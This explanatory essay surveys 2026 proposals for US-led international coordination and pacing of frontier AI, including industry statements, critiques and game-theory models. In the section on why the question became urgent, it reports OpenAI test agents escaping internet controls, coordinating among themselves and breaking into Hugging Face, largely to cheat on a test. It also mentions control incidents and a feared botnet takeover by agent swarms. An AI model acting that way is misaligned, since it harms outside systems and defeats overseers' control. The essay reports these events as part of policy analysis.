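# US-led international coordination on frontier AI development and the role of government support

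## What is being coordinated, and what would it mean for the United States to lead?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. International coordination on frontier AI means governments or companies in different countries agreeing on matters such as which tests a new model has to pass, whom a developer tells when something goes wrong, how quickly the next models may arrive, or who builds them. Proposals for such coordination go back to at least 2023. In 2026 they became more specific, and the heads of several AI companies and more than a thousand of the industry's employees appealed to the US government in particular.

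### The models and who builds them

A developer trains a frontier model by running an enormous calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits the data. The processing power this takes is called compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. Compute gets a lot of attention in AI governance because it is the most physical part of AI development. Algorithms and finished models can be copied as files, but a large training run needs a building full of specialised chips, which only a few countries make. For this reason, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early survey of how governments might organise themselves around the technology, suggested that oversight of data centres could reveal large training runs. It also cited estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about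 tenfold every two years. If that rate has held, matching a model that only a handful of companies could afford to train in 2024 takes about a tenth of the compute in 2026, so any rule about "the frontier" has to account for a threshold that changes over time.

Few developers work at that line. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put six in the top tier as of March: the American companies Anthropic (1,503 points), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481), and the Chinese companies Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424). The points come from people voting on which of two answers they prefer, and are calculated like chess ratings. Under the usual chess formula, the 79 points between Anthropic and DeepSeek mean that voters would pick the American model's answer about 61% of the time, a small lead. Preference votes are only a loose guide to what a model can do against a computer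 network or in a biology laboratory, and developers have released newer models since March. For international coordination, the important point is that all six companies are in the United States or China.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the prospect of AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that each advance contributes to the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the full version in June 2026, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. The company wrote that nobody had reached that point and that the outcome was not inevitable. Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of frontier development, including by slowing or stopping it. Someone who favours pacing can still want progress to continue most of the time, as long as somebody is able to slow or stop it.

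### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a short post that gave the debate its best-known comparison. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the United Nations' nuclear watchdog and dates from 1957 (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*). Under the proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above some threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deployed and secured their models. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The plan was for companies to adopt parts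 of the scheme voluntarily first, and for individual countries to implement it afterwards.

They did not name a country to lead it. They also thought that stopping the technology altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* appeared the same year and took the question apart more carefully. The paper listed eight jobs that an international body might do, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and grouped them into four kinds of institution:

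- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on what the technology can do and how dangerous it is, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The paper's worry was that AI has no deep research literature of that kind to protect the experts from politics.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did. The IAEA is one precedent, and so is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. Standard-setting is slow and AI is fast, and states need a reason to join.
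- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and spread access to them, much as Gavi, the vaccine partnership, does with vaccines. The trouble is that a model useful enough to be worth sharing may also be dangerous to share.
- An AI Safety Project would gather researchers, compute and access to models in one place to work on making AI safe, on the pattern of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It might pull those researchers away from the companies where the models are being made.

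The paper also ranked types of monitoring by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states or companies report on themselves, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. In the next, an outside body reviews whether a country's regulations are good enough. In the most intrusive, inspectors visit large data centres. Consensus gets harder to reach at each step. The paper treated agreements restricting what states themselves may develop, modelled on arms control treaties, only as a "more distant case", but three years later much of the argument is about such agreements.

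### Four activities with one name

"Coordination" covers at least four activities, and they ask very different things of the people who take part.

The mildest form of coordination is common standards and tests. Developers or governments agree on how to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and perhaps on what score should worry them. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) suggested that the leading laboratories could agree on standards for "AI control evaluations", which test whether a developer could keep a misbehaving model in check, and compared these standards to building codes and fire standards. Developers can all continue their work under such standards, and a company that follows them loses only a little if a rival ignores them.

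Sharing information about incidents is somewhat harder, since nobody likes to disclose a failure. It also needs common definitions so that laboratories and governments count the same things. The American government published a first attempt at these on 16 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent, meaning a model that acts on its own over many steps, takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricks an agent into doing harm with planted instructions, because the agencies treat the agent as having followed orders. The guidance also includes a category for near-misses. Reporting is voluntary beyond what the law already requires. Incident sharing between governments is less developed. In September,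 American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Agreements to limit speed or scale are a different kind of coordination, because each participant promises not to do something it would benefit from doing. The limit could be a cap on the size of training runs, a maximum rate of improvement per year or a temporary halt. Anthropic says a real pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides disputes. The company thinks cheating would be tempting, because whoever continued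 in secret could take the lead, and it considers a training run far easier to hide than a missile silo. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* is more optimistic, suggesting that AI's dependence on large computing resources might make big projects easier to track.

The last activity is joint development, in which several governments, with or without companies, pool money, chips and researchers to build frontier AI. This addresses the race by having some of the competitors work together. It doesn't settle what happens to developers outside the project, and members have to trust one another with the finished models.

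OpenAI has used "coordination" for two quite different proposals, either of which a newspaper could accurately report as "OpenAI wants international coordination". In its 2023 post, coordination among the leading developers meant either a project set up by major governments or a yearly limit on capability growth, backed by a new international authority. That would require something close to a treaty. In its 2025 post, the company wrote that a fast-moving superintelligence would require it to work closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries "to coordinate well", particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. A working group of a few dozen officials and engineers could start on that next month.

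### Four ways to lead

"US-led" can also mean several things. In the weakest sense, the United States leads by inviting other countries, proposing a text and collecting signatures. It did this in November 2026, when the State Department announced a declaration on AI supply chains with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. As VOA describes it, the declaration covers the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and the protection of ports, power and networks. It does not cover how companies train or test models. China did not sign, and its foreign ministry responded by objecting to closed and exclusive groupings, so the ability to convene allies may not extend to convening everyone developing frontier AI.

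In a stronger sense, leading means writing the rules. In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to establish what PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) calls "rules and standards". The American office closest to that work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department.

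CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2025) set out the plan for the change. In the autumn of 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence of any kind. OpenAI's 2023 post used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for future systems far beyond human ability.

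The office tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to August 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The office does this technical work on a small budget, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) put at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British equivalent gets. The same article reported that the office had no permanent head in November.

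The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include representing the United States abroad, both to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". They do not include the power to hold a model back. A country can write rules with these aims, but it is less clear whether other countries would regard the result as coordination.

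Leading can also mean enforcing, and here the United States has more leverage because so many of the leading companies are subject to its law. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. That single order changed what people all over the world could use. Making another government keep its promises is much harder. The nearest existing tool is export controls, which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands use to keep certain chips and chip-making equipment from China.

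Finally, the United States could own the project. In a joint programme, the data centres would be on American soil or under American control, Washington would hold the finished models, and partner countries would contribute in exchange for access on agreed terms. This would require far more trust from partners than the other forms of US leadership. Supporting one of those forms also doesn't imply supporting this one. Someone might want the United States to enforce strict limits on its own companies but be appalled at the idea of it owning the world's only frontier model.

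### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Two developments drew attention to these distinctions outside the policy journals. The first was evidence that AI was doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, as the company says, so its results on a standing test are more interesting. In this test, each new model tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

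AI models seem less capable of choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. These are a company's measurements of its own product, in this case with another copy of Claude as the judge, and they describe a fast and tireless assistant more than an independent scientist. But even such an assistant could shorten the time available for diplomacy, and Anthropic points out that the verification regimes for earlier weapons took decades to build.

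The second development was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, pooled their discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, largely in an attempt to cheat on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and spoke of pacing capabilities when the company's safeguards could not keep up. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate analysis, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that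 OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

By the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories said competition was too intense for any one lab to slow down alone.

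## Who has asked the United States to lead, and for what?

Company heads began asking for US leadership two years before employees signed the July petition. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios (2024) in July 2024 that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" to ensure that a democratic vision for AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. He was mostly asking for help in beating China. By the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he had returned to the older nuclear comparison. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying there that the world may need something like the IAEA, able to respond quickly as circumstances change.

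Six more detailed proposals followed between May and September 2026, all from people who run or work at companies that build frontier models. Each gives the US government a role that no other government has. They differ on whether China should be included, whether anyone should have the power to slow development, and how much the US government would have to do.

### A body with China and a coalition without it

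In May, OpenAI backed a global governance body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, lists its likely tasks as setting safety benchmarks for advanced models, sharing information about risks and vulnerabilities, and developing common policy on high-risk deployments. The argument for including China was that the two largest AI industries should keep talking even when their governments disagree about other things. As described there, the body could not inspect a laboratory or hold back a model, so it would be limited to the two milder kinds of coordination, common standards and information sharing.

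A month later the heads of the laboratories spoke to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, at a closed lunch in Évian, France, on 17 June. The remarks of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, leaked in the most detail. PYMNTS, citing CNBC's unnamed source, reported that he wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, and to leave China out. Structured access lets people use a model under conditions its developer controls, without giving them the model's files. Amodei also asked for joint work on the risks of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. PYMNTS compared the proposed arrangement to "a kind of NATO for AI".

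Altman's remarks, which OpenAI itself gave to reporters, had a different emphasis. He described an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a venue for cooperation. He did not exclude anyone or name a leader for the forum. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credits Altman with the idea and describes the forum as "potentially helmed by the US". PYMNTS attributes the idea of excluding China to the tech leaders as a group, but Amodei is the only speaker it links to that idea. These accounts don't support treating the lunch as one agreed proposal.

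Anthropic had also been asking for domestic measures that didn't need another country's agreement. A week before the lunch, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. The company released a regulatory framework alongside the essay. It wanted binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

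### The bargain in Altman's article

On 1 July Altman published an article in the *Financial Times* with a firmer version of his forum. It was now "US-led", and its third job had changed. At Évian the forum was going to be a place for nations to cooperate. In the article, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes it, the forum "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". That turns a discussion group into an exchange of access for compliance, which would work roughly like this:

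1. Government representatives, independent technical experts and others agree on safety standards for advanced models.
2. The forum supplies expert analysis of what the models can do and how dangerous they are, so that members can apply the standards to something.
3. Each country or company decides whether to take part and follow the rules.
4. Those that do get the technology. Those that don't, by implication, go without.

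Altman named global aviation standards and the IAEA as models, according to it-daily's *Global rules for artificial intelligence*.

This design is attractive because it gives members a reason to join besides goodwill. A government that dislikes outside inspection might accept some of it if its hospitals and banks would otherwise have to use last year's models. But this works only if somebody can withhold the technology, and if the technology is worth more to a member than the freedom it gives up.

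Altman's offer depends on Washington being able to cut off other countries' access to AI, which it can do with American models. The order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models came days before the Évian lunch, and PYMNTS notes that it heightened European worries about an American "kill switch" for AI. The countries Altman wants to attract therefore have a recent reason to be nervous about that power.

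The second is shakier because DeepSeek was close behind Anthropic on the preference ratings in March, and a country that can use Chinese models gives up less by staying outside an American forum. Preference votes could easily understate the gap on harder work, which would make the offer stronger than it looks. Either way, its value depends on the size of the American lead, and nobody can guarantee members how large that lead will be in three years.

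The bargain as Altman puts it also gives users of frontier AI a much clearer reason to behave well than it gives developers. OpenAI already has access to its own models, so a frontier developer like it would have to get something else out of membership, such as customers in the other member countries. Altman's sentence doesn't mention any such benefit.

The sentence also leaves out who decides that a member has broken the rules, and whether that member loses models it already uses. It doesn't say whether developers have to supply everyone who qualifies, or at what price, or whether China could qualify. It doesn't mention speed, so a company could presumably meet every standard and still race. SiliconANGLE reports Altman's argument that no single country should dominate the technology, which is in tension with having one country lead the body that distributes it.

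Two weeks later, OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented state laws in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a national standard, which would in turn be groundwork for "a US-led global framework". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the move from state laws to a national standard "reverse federalism", in which states converge on similar rules and Congress eventually turns them into federal law.

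### The employees' letter

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and Willison reported 1,324 by early August. Both junior and senior staff signed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist, and senior people at Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

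The letter's signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI progress across the whole frontier. They think the leading companies are close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say the obstacles to pacing progress include both competitive pressure and a lack of tools. They do not request a pause, a cap or a date, though headlines about the letter tended to say that AI researchers wanted to slow AI down. The AI blogger thezvi, who strongly endorsed the letter and would have gone further, also read it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a request to prepare mechanisms for later, not to change the pace now.

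A person can want tools for slowing AI development without wanting to slow it now, but building them only makes sense if they might be needed. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims that the letter's signatories seem to be assuming: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow it is a good way to handle the risk. They think a government can be very unsure about the first two and still act on the third, as long as it picks measures that would do little harm if the worry turns out to be overblown. They also think that with good preparation, AI's capabilities might progress faster than they do today with the risks under control, in which case the tools could be useful even to someone who never wants to slow anything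 down.

OpenAI and Anthropic also posted support for the letter from their official accounts. Fist and Khan note that Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". According to Axios, he said on the Wednesday that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. His forum article four weeks earlier had been about standards and access, but by the end of July he was publicly considering the harder kind of coordination, in which companies slow down.

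### OpenAI's plan: rules at home first

At least one request went to the laboratories rather than to Washington. On 4 September, the lawmakers who led the writing of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety urged all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They wrote, in a statement hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

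OpenAI's answer to the question of who should act came five days later, and it was everybody. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, gave the company four tasks:

- work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities
- support state bills until Congress acts, including four in California
- build voluntary standards with other laboratories, "with or without government support"
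- advocate for compatible international approaches, including on when and how development should slow or stop

The national law would cover common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, rules for reporting incidents, national preparedness and shared measures of progress towards RSI. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. He also wanted companies to notify affected parties promptly if a model in development or testing bypasses another organisation's security controls without authorisation and accesses its protected systems or data, as OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face in July.

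The international part is the least developed of the four. Lehane argues that the United States can't lead other countries until it has credible rules of its own. He proposes coordinating "compatible" standards, which each country can write and enforce itself as long as they more or less match, without an international authority of the kind OpenAI's leaders imagined in 2023. Such standards are far easier to negotiate, but a country's promise to slow down is then reliable only if that country is willing to enforce it.

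Still, this is the strongest text on slowing development that OpenAI published in the period. Lehane wrote that governments should establish shared safety bars for when development slows or stops, and that safety should take priority if a developer can't meet them without slowing the growth of capabilities.

### Amodei's three steps

Three days after Lehane's post, Amodei (2026) set out the year's most complete plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents does. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), but he doesn't show how he arrived at that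 timeframe.

In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. People can learn more from the failures of current models, so time spent studying them is worth more. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. It doesn't mean halting training.

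The first step is embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training processes behind them. Because they could see how the company made a model, and not just the model it chose to hand over for an ordinary evaluation, they might notice that a promised safeguard was switched off for a fortnight. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying that evaluators can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and regards them as the key to verifying any later promise about pace.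 Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei writes that some useful forms of this are "legally challenging, and will require government support". In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) identifies this support as a waiver from antitrust law that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on pace.

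In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which Amodei models on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap missiles. He also wants tighter controls on chips going to China and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The New Indian Express objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time.

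I think the two policies are less contradictory than they sound if they act on different countries, with export controls holding China back while Americans use some of the resulting lead for safety work. But the third step becomes harder because Washington is asking China to cooperate while deliberately restraining it.

Within hours, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed what Miller calls "variations", but their positions differed. Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This is nearly the opposite of Amodei's concern, since a model used only inside a company can still help build the next one.

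On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added detail by proposing five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, describes the second principle as mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, with the government able to block a model's release or even its training if the risk is unacceptable. For the speed limit, Amodei wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own new models this way, except for safety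 work, and has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

In the same essay, Amodei restates his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In June he had reportedly wanted China outside the coalition. These positions are compatible if the coalition is for sharing models and chips among allies, and the talks with Beijing happen separately.

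### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Members | Function | What members gain | Power to slow development | Enforcement | Asked of Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's global body, May | Leading governments, including China | Safety benchmarks, shared information on risks | A channel between rivals | None reported | None reported | Lead it and accept China as a member |
| Coalition at the G7 lunch, June | Allied countries, without China | Rules and standards, joint work on cyber and biological threats | Structured access to models, trade in chips | None reported | None reported | Lead it |
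| Altman's forum, July | Countries and companies that follow the rules | Standards, analysis of capabilities and risks | Access to the technology | None reported | Loss of access, by implication | Lead it |
| Employees' letter, July | Left open | Developing tools for pacing | The option of slowing down together | The tools would make it possible | Left open | Support an international effort |
| Lehane's programme, September | The United States first, then countries with compatible rules | Testing, monitoring, incident reports, measures of RSI | Public trust and wider adoption | Shared safety bars for slowing or stopping | Federal law at home, nothing named abroad | Pass a mandatory law |
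| Amodei's three steps, September | Companies in democracies, later authoritarian governments | Evaluators, common standards, limits on pace | Time for safety work without losing ground to rivals | Yes, by agreement or law | Evaluators inside each company, backed by law | Require evaluators, waive antitrust law, negotiate with China |

Altman's forum and the coalition at Évian offer foreign governments the access to American models that they want, but nobody involved is reported to have asked for a power to slow development. Lehane and Amodei do want that power, but neither offers foreign governments much for accepting it except a safer world. An obvious next proposal would be to give countries access to the models if they accept limits on the speed of development, but none of the six does this.

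### Rules that suit the companies

Critics on the left and right have noticed that the companies asking for rules would have a large say in writing them. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains the worry with the economic idea of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic voluntarily accepts the burden of evaluators. If the state then requires evaluators everywhere, Anthropic's competitors must take on a burden that Anthropic has already learned to live with. The article also invokes Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after the smugglers and preachers who both benefited from bans on selling alcohol, and says that in this case one party plays both roles.

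Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and doubts that the industry should police itself. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* criticizes the evaluators. It reports that some of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, and that Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found that organisation, has since joined Anthropic, where his wife Daniela, Amodei's sister, is president. Anthropic has since hired Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years according to the same article. The worry about METR is family ties, while the worry about Accenture is that it depends on Anthropic's money.

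Lehane replies that the rules would bind only the handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, not start-ups or small developers. He also says the real private governance is the existing arrangement, in which the laboratories largely set their own rules. Amodei mentions that people accuse him of regulatory capture, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

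Lehane's point about start-ups holds as long as the threshold stays high, but it doesn't answer Il Foglio's concern about competition among the big laboratories. Amodei has a stronger defence in the waiting period he asks Congch to require, which is 60 to 90 days when Anthropic now waits 14, so the law would slow his own company too. But it would slow its rivals equally, and a company in the lead may welcome that. The way evaluators are appointed is a better test of whether the critics are right. The arrangement is open to the abuse that The American Conservative describes if the companies choose and pay the evaluators, and less so if a government licenses them, though the government would then need watching. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur, complains that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold the kill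 switch.

The first months of the voluntary version have been mixed. Amodei reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, but thezvi thinks the companies are letting evaluators in without the full employee-like access they promised, to protect their intellectual property. Brookings' response to the G7 lunch, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), had already called for less reliance on goodwill. It recommends accepting the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help set the standards and the results are enforceable.

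### What would anyone measure?

The other common complaint is vagueness. Fortune (2026) called the employees' letter "notably careful and slightly vague", and guessed that the signatories were thinking of the regulatory climate, since the government had recently delayed one of OpenAI's models and suspended two of Anthropic's. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier that everyone now wants to pace, although he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

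Several signatories say much the same in comments that The Decoder collected from the letter's website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, mostly wants people to recognize that coordination is needed. He would rather the laboratories designed the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in, even though the letter is addressed to the US government.

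I don't think vagueness is much of a fault in a letter that asks for tools to be developed. If the signatories knew how to pace frontier AI development, they would not need to ask for research on it. Vagueness is a bigger problem for Amodei's plan, which contains actual limits. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles that SALT capped, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that limits on the inputs to training may be "gameable".

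The waiting period in his November essay partly avoids this problem, because an evaluator inside the company can check a date far more easily than a rate of improvement. It also sets the speed limit as a number. If every new model has to wait 90 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most about four handovers a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's present 14-day wait would allow 26. The rule limits how often a new model can start work on its successor, but not how much better each successor is.

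## Why would AI companies need a government to coordinate?

The usual argument is that every company would like the whole industry to slow down, but none can risk going first. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each make the choice that is best for them individually and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A simple numerical example shows what a government could contribute, and that the argument depends on how much the companies value slowing down together, which outsiders can only guess.

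### Two developers, two speeds

Suppose two equally strong developers each decide whether to pace or race before learning the other's choice. The payoffs are on an arbitrary scale where higher is better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when both could have paced and got 3. Exchanging promises first doesn't help, because even if A trusts B's promise completely, A gains a point by breaking its own.

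Suppose an inspector detects racing with probability *d*, and a developer caught racing loses *p* as a penalty. The expected penalty for racing is then *dp*. Racing against a rival who paces is now worth 4 − *dp*, compared with 3 for pacing. Racing against a rival who races is worth 1 − *dp*, compared with 0 for pacing. Pacing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as *dp* is more than 1. The penalty has to be more than 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and more than 10 if they catch one in ten.

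In those figures, winning alone is worth only a little more than pacing together. If the lone racer got 13 instead of 4, *dp* would have to exceed 10 to stop a developer from racing past a rival who paces, and with a 50% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed 20. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been boasting of a $30 trillion total addressable market, meaning all the sales it could compete for. A company that expected even a small share of that for being first could treat an ordinary corporate fine as a business expense.

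### When trust is enough

The incentives change if each developer gets 5 instead of 3 when both pace, perhaps because each has concluded that a race could end badly for the winner too. If its rival paces, A gets 5 by pacing and 4 by racing, so it paces. If its rival races, A still gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing, so it races. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

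In this game, each developer prefers to pace if the other does, but may race if it fears the other will race. If A thinks that B will pace with probability *q*, pacing is worth 5*q* to A on average and racing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), so pacing is better when *q* is above one half. A convener with no power to punish could therefore lead both developers to pace by raising their confidence in each other from 40% to 60%, for example by publishing who has slowed down and letting outsiders confirm it.

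Trust is harder to establish among more developers. Six companies were in the top tier in March. If a single racer would spoil the arrangement, each company needs to see more than a 50% chance that all five others will pace, which takes about 87% confidence in each one if their decisions are independent. Two of the six are Chinese, and an American convener can't easily vouch for them. Penalties help here too, and they can be much smaller than in the first game. Between two developers, an expected penalty of 0.5 lowers the confidence each needs from 50% to 25%.

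### Which game are the companies playing?

Most public statements by people at the companies fit both games. The employees who signed the July letter cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, but a company that slows down alone scores 0 in both tables. The games differ in whether a company would slow down if it knew that its rivals had.

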